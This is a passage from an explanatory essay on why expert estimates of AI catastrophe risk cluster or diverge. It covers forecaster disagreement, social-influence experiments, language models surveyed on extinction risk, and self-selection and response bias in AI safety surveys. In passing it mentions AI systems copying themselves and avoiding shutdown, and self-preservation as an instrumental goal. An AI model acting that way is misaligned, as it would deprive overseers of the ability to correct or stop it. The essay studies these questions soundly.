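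The same people also tended to be optimistic or pessimistic year after year. Among long-range growth forecasters, someone in the most optimistic third had a 66% chance of staying there the next year, and someone in the most pessimistic third had a 58% chance. Both figures would have been 33% if relative positions had changed at random. If forecasters disagreed because they had different private news, a person would be more likely to be optimistic one year and pessimistic the next.

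Experience didn't remove these differences. More frequent participants disagreed about as much as the others, and Patton and Timmermann saw no sign that beliefs had converged after 18 years. They cite a theoretical result that people who are unsure how to interpret evidence may never agree, even if they all see the same endless series of signals.

Disagreement also grows when the economy is in trouble. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, found that the interquartile range of forecasts for output, unemployment and similar quantities widens by about 40% in recessions. Patton and Timmermann attribute this to forecasters relying more on their priors at such times. Estimates of the "natural" unemployment rate (the rate when the economy is in balance), which nobody can observe directly, show a similar pattern. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey,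 the highest and lowest estimates were 2.5 percentage points apart during the pandemic in 2020 and 0.8 points in 2026.

Most estimates of AI catastrophe extend decades ahead, and AI catastrophe has no long-run average to estimate. If economists can keep different priors through 18 years of seeing the same results, AI experts could disagree for just as long even if none of them has private evidence.

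### Estimates with no measurable error

We can't calculate a ratio of error to spread for catastrophe estimates because, as with the nuclear forecasts, a single outcome can't show which probability was right.

Economists can test forecasters against repeated outcomes, which is impossible for forecasts of human extinction. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 15% chance that output will fall in the next quarter, another always gives 30%, and the true chance is always 15%. One quarter's result would barely help to tell which forecaster was better, but after about 49 quarters, or 12 years, the record would typically favour the better one by 20 to 1.

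So for AI we know the spread, but not the shared error. If the summit attendees had no shared error, and their average in log-odds was close to their median of 25%, the average of their 59 answers would typically be within about three percentage points of the correct figure. If their shared error were three times their spread, the lowest ratio that Guedj and Bouchaud report, the correct figure could easily be 0.6% or 95%, even though the attendees' answers would look the same as they would with no shared error.

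## What contact and shared sources do to the spread

A narrow range of AI estimates could mean that people copied one another or that they all read the same material. Surveys record only the final answers. In an experiment, researchers can control what participants learn about one another and can choose questions with known answers.

### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, split 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's answers on the last two. An answer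 within 40% of the truth earned money and a closer one earned more, so nobody gained by agreeing with the group.

The questions resemble AI risk in that many students got the order of magnitude wrong. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the average first answer was 2,644 because a few answers were enormous. The average on a logarithmic scale was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used that scale to measure spread and error.

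The students' answers moved much closer together when they could see one another's, and hardly at all when they could not. Contact made the students more confident, even though the error of the group's average barely changed and the truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. In a group of 12, the ideal is six answers on each side of the truth. Contact left about one fewer answer on the smaller side than in the control condition.

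Individual students did benefit, as a simple identity shows:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + variance of the answers

Suppose the true value is 12 and two people answer 10 and 20. Their average is 15, which has a squared error of 9. The variance of their answers is 25, and their individual squared errors average 34. If both move to 15, the variance falls to zero and the average individual squared error falls to 9. The group's average is no more accurate than before, but an outsider now sees two people agreeing on a wrong number.

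In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) argue that the Zurich experiment's groups of 12 were too small to reveal an improvement in the average. They calculate that it had less than an even chance of detecting one. Their own online experiment had 34 groups of 40 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats, then had two chances to revise.

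In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In another 13, one central person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only the central person's answer. Members of the remaining eight groups had no contact with each other. The table gives results in standard deviations of people's first answers.

| Group | Spread, first answer | Spread, third answer | Error of average, first answer | Error of average, third answer |
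|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Everyone linked to four others | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, on the side of the truth | fell | | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, on the wrong side | fell | | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In groups where everyone had equal influence, the spread fell by 43% and the average became about 11% more accurate. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to people with better answers, who revised less than others even when they were equally far from their neighbours' average. If everyone had given their neighbours the same weight, the spread would have shrunk but the group's average would not have moved. In groups with one person at the centre, the result depended on whether that person's answer lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth. titotal's imagined community, which drifts towards a famous thinker's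 5%, also has one person at the centre.

Contact made the spread a worse guide to error even in the groups with equal influence, where it improved accuracy. The average's error fell, but the spread fell proportionally more, so the ratio of error to spread rose from 0.73 to 1.13. Anyone who judged reliability by how close the final answers were would have overestimated how much the group had learned.

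There may be no general answer to whether contact helps on balance. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a model that reproduces earlier experimental results and concludes that the effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group is initially.

Experiments like these can show how strongly people respond to others' numbers, and that answers can converge without any reward for conformity. They don't show whether convergence on a catastrophe estimate brings it closer to the truth. In Becker's experiment, accuracy improved because the people with better answers revised them less. We don't know whether people with better estimates of AI risk also revise less, or even who those people are. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-run risk.

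The size of the effect may not carry over to AI risk either, because few people have firm opinions about the number of sweets in a jar. Someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years has more reason to stick to their own estimate after seeing a stranger's, while a newcomer forming a first estimate may respond more like Becker's participants.

### Contact between people who disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that tested how people with firm views respond to contact with each other. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed. The concerned ones were all specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They spent dozens of hours reading, debating and looking for cruxes, which are questions resolvable by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100.

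The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a difference of a factor of about 170, or 5.3 in log-odds. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project, so the gap was about as wide at the start. Participants in the 2022 tournament had not converged either, but this project gave a small group more time and a more specific task.

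Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

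The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* attributes more of the disagreement to four longer-term questions:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed human abilities in all relevant areas
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

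The two sides were much closer on the broader question of whether AI will cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, a gap of 0.4 in log-odds. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about when AI would do severe harm and what form the harm would take.

The organisers selected people for their disagreement, so the 5.3 gap can't be used to estimate the spread in an ordinary group. Its persistence is more informative, because participants had every opportunity to move towards a compromise figure and did not. But sceptics who resist concerned strangers might still conform to fellow sceptics, and concerned participants might conform to each other. The project did not test influence within a camp, which is the kind that critics of the AI safety community have in mind.

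Scientists in other fields respond similarly to such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars described a change in beliefs, 24% described no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a gentler form of contact. In September 2025 they asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk, including the probability of a catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses). In October and November the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, along with anonymous explanations, and could revise their own answers. After three rounds they still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. The survey filled in each expert's previous answers automatically,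 which made it easier to leave them unchanged.

### Agreement without contact

Language models are an extreme case of shared sources. In November 2026, Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model answered without access to the web or to any other model's answer. Kauk ran every query five times and averaged the results.

The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23.0. In log-odds, the middle 90% of the models' estimates was 1.6 wide, narrower than the middle half of the 2026 summit answers. If the models' log-odds follow a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.5, compared with about 1.3 for the summit attendees.

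Averaging five runs of each model slightly narrows the models' spread relative to that of people, who answered only once. About half of the variance in single answers came from differences between runs of the same model. Without the averaging, the models' standard deviation would be roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

Estimates from newer models were closer together, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones. The typical estimate did not clearly change. But the newer models' estimates were also more uncertain, with higher upper limits on their 90% confidence ranges for the probability.

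Kauk does not treat the AI models' estimates as independent judgements. The models' training data probably included published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train models to respond in particular ways, and may use similar methods. A model's answer is therefore plausibly an average of what people have written, adjusted by its developer. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans.

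The estimates did differ, however, and more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher ones. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk thinks newer models may rely partly on knowledge of their own abilities, but the results would look much the same if those models had only learned from more of the same text.

The models are like the hundred people who read one book about AI, except that the models' training data also contains other people's estimates. Human readers can have the same problem. Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, read his probabilities along with his argument. Kauk suggests checking whether models still give similar estimates when developers withhold published estimates from the training data. A similar test for people would give some readers the report with its numbers removed.

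People who read the same few arguments should still disagree more than the models did, because they differ in education, profession and temperament and have learned most of what they know from other sources. A standard deviation of 0.5 is therefore a plausible minimum for people who have read similar things. But the models' results show that, even without discussion, friendship or fear of looking foolish, estimates can be much closer together than the summit attendees' were.

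### Pressure on stated estimates

One commenter described such a fear in a discussion of Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of AI risk specialists. The year before, they had answered a similar survey, which they believed was anonymous. They gave 65% to claims that they expected many respected colleagues to give 10%, and felt uneasy about making themselves or their community look weird. They reported their real estimate anyway. But they had also noticed that they unintentionally gave unusually low probabilities for AI's arrival in two conversations with people likely to be put off by high numbers.

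Bensinger suggested that this pressure arises because someone who calls a new danger unlikely but worth preparing for sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a prophet of doom. If people with high estimates lower them for this reason, the spread shrinks. If the commenter had written 31% instead of 65%, they would have moved halfway to 10% in log-odds.

Pressure could also push estimates up. Bensinger acknowledged that respondents might have known that he thought the risk was high and that he worked at an institute known for pessimism. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if embarrassment were keeping public estimates low, anonymous surveys should have produced higher ones. Bensinger's survey did, but three earlier anonymous surveys had given noticeably lower figures than his.

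These accounts show that the pressure exists, but we can't tell from a few people's recollections how common or strong it is. The accounts are also several years old, and the heads of AI companies now publicly give estimates of 10% or 25%. A researcher who says 20% therefore has less reason to worry about seeming strange, and one who says 0.1% may have more.

People can conform only to what they think others believe, and they may be wrong about that. Before the 2021 results came out, two readers of Bensinger's announcement predicted medians of 10% and 6% for the question about too little technical safety research. The actual median was 20%. As with the climate scientists, conforming to such different guesses would do little to bring people's answers together.

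Estimates may also be closer together when people expect others to see them. In the Zurich experiment, students' first answers seemed less spread out when they were going to be shared with the group, although nobody had seen anyone else's yet. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the students expected to feel uncomfortable if their answers were far from the rest. The difference came mainly from the questions about crime, so the effect may not be general.

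### From a narrow spread to herding

A narrow spread is evidence of herding only if it is more likely with herding than without it. By the usual rule for updating on evidence,

odds of herding afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of so narrow a spread with herding / chance of it without herding)

Suppose the probability that a group is herding starts at 50%, and that herding would produce a spread as narrow as the one observed 80% of the time. If such a spread would occur only 10% of the time without herding, observing it raises the probability of herding to 89%. If shared evidence alone would produce it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 57%.

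Herding could be strong enough to explain the summit attendees' narrow range. The middle half of AI researchers' answers in 2023 was 3.2 wide in log-odds. A reduction of 43%, as in Becker's groups with equal influence, would bring it to 1.8, the same as the attendees'. The match is partly luck, since Becker's participants were estimating calories and hats, and AI researchers influence one another too. People in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects moved much less. Shared sources could also be strong enough, since they brought the language models' estimates closer together than the attendees' without any contact between the models. Because either explanation could produce so narrow a range, the range alone is weak evidence for one over the other.

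Other observations could do more:

| Observation | If people adjust to others' estimates | If they agree because they share evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A random half of respondents see others' estimates before answering | Their answers are closer together than the other half's | Both halves are about equally spread out |
| One random group sees a published median of 5%, and another sees one of 25% | The second group gives higher answers | The groups give similar answers |
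| People report both their own reading of the evidence and a figure that allows for others' views | The first set of answers is more spread out | Both sets have a similar spread |
| People estimate a related risk for which nobody has published a figure | They agree much less than on the famous question | They agree about as well, if the evidence is as good |
| People estimate each step of an argument as well as the total | The totals are closer together than the steps imply | The totals are about as far apart as the steps imply |

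The first two tests would detect influence, but not necessarily herding, because a sensible person may treat a colleague's estimate as information. To tell these apart, researchers could ask some respondents for named answers and others for anonymous ones. Anonymity should change the answers of people who are protecting their reputations, but not of people who trust their colleagues' judgement. Researchers could also let people exchange arguments without numbers, as the Carnegie Endowment did in its nuclear workshops.

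A negative result would be harder to interpret. People who have worked in AI safety for years have already heard many of their colleagues' estimates, so seeing them again might change nothing even if herding shaped their views long ago. Researchers would learn more by surveying people before they enter the field and again a few years later, and by tracking those who leave.

We can already apply the last test in the table to the reviews of Carlsmith's report. If reviewers had adjusted their answers to reach a respectable total, those who gave a high probability for one premise would tend to give a low one for another, so the correlation between their answers would be negative. The correlation was about +0.2 among the eight reviewers whose answers fit the product model and about +0.03 among the superforecasters. Neither result suggests that people were aiming for a common total, but eight reviewers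 is a very small sample, and people could still have copied the probabilities of individual premises.

If answers in log-odds follow a bell curve, the first test would need about 26 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in spread as large as Becker's. The organisers of the next summit could therefore run it with no more respondents than they had in 2026. Detecting a reduction of only 10% would take about 700 people in each half, more than the whole field of AI safety could easily supply.

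## How self-selection into AI safety changes the observed range

A group's estimates can also be close together because people with other views never joined it. None of the 59 people who published their answers from the 2026 summit put the risk below 5%, while roughly a quarter of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put it at about 1% or less.

Self-selection occurs when people enter or leave a group partly because of the estimate they already hold. A survey of AI safety specialists includes a person's estimate only if they enter the field, stay in it, are invited to take part, respond and are willing to state a number. Even mild filters have a large combined effect. If someone who puts the risk at 1% is half as likely to pass each of these five filters as someone who puts it at 30%, they are only 1/32 as likely to appear in the results.

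### What a cut-off does to a group's estimates

Suppose nobody takes up AI safety work unless they put the risk above some minimum. Statisticians call this truncation, the removal of part of a distribution. Let log-odds in the wider population follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let c be the minimum in log-odds. Two numbers describe how severe the cut is:

a = (c − μ) / σ

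λ = (height of the standard bell curve at a) / (share of the standard bell curve above a)

The people who enter then have

mean log-odds = μ + σλ

variance of log-odds = σ²(1 + aλ − λ²)

This variance is always smaller than σ², so a minimum always brings the group closer together in log-odds.

For example, suppose the population's log-odds have a mean of −3, which is about 5%, and a standard deviation of 2. If the minimum is 10%, then a is 0.40, λ is 1.07, and about a third of the population enters. The entrants' standard deviation is 1.07 in log-odds, just over half the population's. In percentage points, however, it is slightly higher than the population's, at about 21 rather than 19, because the cut-off removes people whose answers are near zero. Selection can therefore produce the pattern in the real surveys, where the summit attendees were about as far apart as AI researchers in percentage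 points but much closer together in log-odds.

A strict minimum is unrealistic, since people also choose jobs for the salary, the colleagues or the intellectual interest. We can represent these other reasons by adding a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, to each person's log-odds before applying the 10% cut-off. Someone whose estimate is 10% then has an even chance of entering the field, someone at 4% has a 16% chance, and someone at 23% has an 84% chance.

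| | Population | Strict 10% minimum | Gradual filter | 2026 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| Middle half | 1.3% to 16% | 15% to 43% | 11% to 42% | 14% to 50% |
| Width of middle half, log-odds | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Standard deviation, log-odds | 2.0 | 1.07 | 1.32 | about 1.3 |
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 19 | 21 | 23 | 24 |

The gradual filter narrows the range less than the strict one because it lets in some people with low estimates. The summit's lowest answer was 5%, so the real filter wasn't a strict minimum of 10%. But under the gradual filter, about four of 59 people would have answered below 5%, and nobody at the summit did. If this kind of model is right, the real filter was gradual but steeper than the one in the table.

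The 10% threshold was chosen freely and makes the median 25%, so the matching medians are not evidence of selection. With a strict minimum of 1%, the median would be 8% and the standard deviation 1.51. With a minimum of 20%, they would be 38% and 0.95. The population's standard deviation of 2 was also a choice, and the middle half of AI researchers' answers in 2023 implies about 2.4. With that figure and a minimum of 7%, the entrants' median is 25% and their middle half runs from 13% to 49%, almost exactly as at the summit.

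The close match is partly luck. The two surveys asked different questions, more than two years apart. AI safety also recruits philosophers, economists and others who were never AI researchers. The model shows that selection could explain the summit's narrow range without any herding, but it doesn't show that selection was the actual cause.

### Selection or learning

People may instead become more concerned because they study the problem. If sound arguments raised the specialists' estimates, those estimates are evidence that the danger is serious, but a high median mainly reflects who joined the field if people chose it because they were already worried.

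Learning could also have narrowed the range. Suppose studying AI risk moves everyone a third of the way, in log-odds, towards 94%. The population in the example would then have a median of 25% and a standard deviation of 1.33, as at the summit, without anyone being kept out. The shapes would differ slightly, because this kind of learning leaves a symmetrical bell curve, while a minimum cuts off the lower side and leaves a longer upper one. The middle half of the summit's answers ran from 0.72 below the median to 1.10 above it in log-odds, which favours selection. But with only 59 answers, many of them round numbers, chance could easily produce that difference.

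Field's survey of 111 AI experts shows why it is hard to separate the two explanations. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and asked how well they knew several AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in that opinion. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Only 15% of those who knew the concept agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

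Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the same results would appear if people who found the danger absurd never read about it. AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, made up only 9% of respondents. Their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. A few well-read and very worried people could produce much of a correlation as weak as −0.23, even if reading made no difference to anyone else.

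Field tested the effect of learning by giving each participant one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people got past this stage. This is a better test of learning than the correlation because, with random assignment, selection cannot explain a difference between the groups. However, a few minutes of reading may have little in common with years of work.

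Kestin and Soares found a clearer effect after a longer event. In March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard based on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The answers were anonymous, but some people may still have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

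Selection probably affected the audience's views more than the talk did. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, and 70% of American voters did in 2023. Concern may have grown since those surveys, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

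Before the talk, audience members who had heard more about AI risk did not give significantly higher estimates. This also seems to be evidence against the idea that learning about the risk raises estimates, but selection could have hidden a real effect. Someone who knows little about AI risk and isn't worried has no reason to spend an evening on it, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than most newcomers. The audience's answers therefore can't show how knowledge and concern are related among people in general.

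### The case of philosophers of religion

A similar puzzle arises with philosophers of religion, 60% to 73% of whom believed in God in three earlier surveys, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers. A believer might say the specialists know the arguments best, while a sceptic might say believers are more likely to choose the subject.

In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked 139 philosophers of religion why they entered the field and how their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for specialising. Seventeen had gone from belief to atheism or agnosticism and 13 had gone the other way, so changes of mind had reduced the number of believers by four, or 3% of the sample. The gap in belief between these specialists and other philosophers was at least 45 percentage points in all three earlier surveys,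 so nearly all of it seems to come from who enters the field.

De Cruz's respondents described their histories from memory, and some had changed their minds as undergraduates, before they specialised. The survey also missed anyone who lost their faith and then left the subject. Even so, De Cruz had information about earlier beliefs, which Field's survey lacks.

Philosophers of religion are an imperfect comparison for AI safety researchers because many of them grew up with their faith, while few people grow up believing that AI will destroy humanity. Most recruits to AI safety must have learned about the danger later. A student who reads an argument, finds it convincing and then applies for a job has both learned and self-selected. If an employer first asks for the student's estimate at the job interview, the effect of the argument will look like selection.

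### What data could separate them

The surveys of future specialists that could help detect herding could also separate learning from selection, especially if they began before people met the arguments. Universities could survey new computer science students, and AI safety training programmes could survey all their applicants. The AI researchers' median of 5% and the summit attendees' 25% are 1.85 apart in log-odds. If people who later became specialists had given a median of 18% when they applied, about 1.4 of that gap would already have existed, and only 0.4 could come from what they learned or copied afterwards.

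Programmes that turn away many applicants could also track the estimates of those who narrowly missed a place. These applicants should resemble those who were narrowly accepted, so if the two groups' estimates later diverged, the likely cause would be the training or the work that followed. Long-term studies of AI researchers are feasible, since *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) combines a new sample with a panel whose members answer more than one survey.

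Tracking people who leave is just as important, because departures can be mistaken for learning. Suppose 100 specialists all start at 20%, and over several years half drop to 8% while the other half rise to 40%. In log-odds, these changes roughly cancel, so the group is no more worried on average. But if everyone who dropped to 8% leaves the field, the 50 who stay all say 40%. Someone comparing newcomers with veterans would conclude that experience doubles people's estimates.

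Nobody has measured how often people leave AI safety because they change their minds about the danger. Philosophers of religion can change their minds and stay in the field. Seven of the 25 atheists in De Cruz's survey had once been believers, and they could go on teaching and writing about the same arguments from the other side. A technical AI safety researcher who decides that the danger is negligible has less reason to keep working on it. Researchers who think the danger is extreme may also leave, if they conclude that research cannot help and turn to political campaigning. Departures at both ends would narrow the range of estimates without moving the median much.

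### Who receives an invitation

Organisers of surveys and meetings add to self-selection by choosing whom to invite. After the results of the 2026 summit appeared, one critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees largely because they agreed with a set of ideas that, in his view, represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also complained that the organisers had recommended essays by prominent supporters of those ideas before polling the attendees. One organiser accepted in reply that there was some selection, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk. But he thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the essays had less influence than the critic implied.

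Another critic named five groups with distinct views that the summit might have missed, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. The critic also worried that the survey gave equal weight to a few influential thinkers and many less influential people.

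MIRI's staff gave very high estimates in the 2021 survey of specialists, while academic researchers tend to give much lower ones. An invitation list that favours the middle of the field would remove estimates from both ends of the range, making it narrower than self-selection into the field alone would. Nobody has published the estimates of people the organisers didn't invite, so we can't tell how large this effect was. The 59 respondents had also agreed to make their answers public, which is another form of selection.

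Even an organiser who looks for variety can miss people at both ends of the range of opinion. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) chose people partly for their diverse opinions and backgrounds, but everyone approached already took the existential threat at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, had nearly the opposite problem, because he sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI.

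The organisers of the 2023 survey of AI researchers chose which conferences and journals to draw on, though they did not pick individuals. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the organisers left out the leading AI ethics conferences. People who work on present harms such as discrimination often regard talk of extinction as a distraction, so including them might have lowered the estimates.

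### Who answers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported how many people in each replied. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs, and to estimate the probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of catastrophe |
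|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees at two conferences on general AI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

The groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest estimates. They had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, so they knew who was running the survey. The overall mean was 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited would have lowered it to about 12%. Even that figure assumes that people who didn't reply held the same views as those in their group who did.

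To check this assumption, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited researchers, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two highly cited researchers expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. But three people are too few to settle the matter, and the comparison covered when human-level AI would arrive, not the risk of catastrophe. The 25 who still didn't respond may also have differed from the three who did.

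The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research and a main speaker at the philosophy conference, was one of those who refused to answer the questionnaire. He called it biased and a waste of time, and thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. His estimate would presumably have been very low.

Later organisers tried to stop people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey whose invitation did not mention its subject. The paper compares 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and rules out a large bias from the characteristics it measured, but not from opinions, which it could not measure. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that respondents had published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics, but it found no worrying level of bias overall.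 Mitchell ignored her invitation in 2023 because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers, and she suspected that such surveys attract more junior people.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that checks for response bias on some questions in the 2023 survey found none large enough to matter much. Everyone was also offered payment, after a trial in which it substantially raised the response rate. Payment should help because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.

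About 85% of the invited researchers did not reply, and a moderate bias in who replied could shift the median. About half of those who answered the main extinction question gave 5% or more. If such people were twice as likely to reply as those with lower estimates, only a third of all the invited researchers would have put the risk at 5% or more, and the median for the whole group would be between 1% and 5%.

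### Selection among sceptics

Self-selection also affects people who think the risk is low. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers' choice of career could bias their estimates downwards. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a reason not to build it, so those who build it may be unusually optimistic. Some worried people join AI companies to make the technology safer, which works against this effect.

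A single population can therefore divide into what look like two opposing camps without anyone changing their mind or listening only to allies. In the example with a strict 10% minimum, the median estimate is 25% among people who enter AI safety and 2% among those who stay out. The spread in log-odds is 1.07 and 1.36 respectively, compared with 2 in the original population. In reality, far less than a third of AI researchers work on safety, so their departure can hardly have changed the distribution of views among the rest. Departures could matter more in a small pool, such as superforecasters with an interest in AI, if those who become worried leave forecasting to work on the problem.

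Some sceptics also refuse to give numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he opened the 2023 survey, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that many questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk, and that some required him to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. A vague invitation could not prevent this, because he decided after reading the questions. However, 95% of the recorded responses were complete, so few people seem to have given up partway, though those who left at the start may not have been counted.

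Other sceptics answer and then regret it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later complained that the survey encouraged baseless speculation because it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk.

People with high estimates may also keep them private. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one commenter suggested that public estimates might skew lower, perhaps because people with moderate views are more willing to attach their names to them. Public statements would then omit some of the highest estimates, while survey answers omit some of the lowest.

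An open question avoids part of the problem, since respondents can answer it without treating extinction as a serious possibility. Ananya Karanam, of University College London, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Their answers were very different from the headlines about existential threats. But we can't infer a person's probability of catastrophe from their greatest worry. Someone could worry most about misinformation because it is already happening, and still put the risk of extinction at 5%.

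If the people who refuse to give numbers would mostly have given tiny ones, surveys understate the spread in log-odds. Suppose 15% of AI researchers refuse, and all of them would have answered below 1%. Including them would move the bottom of the middle half from the 25th percentile of the actual answers to the 12th, but the top only from the 75th to the 71st. But some refusers may have no probability in mind. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and wants researchers to assess each risk in detail instead. Assigning him 0.1% would widen the range by adding a belief he may not hold.
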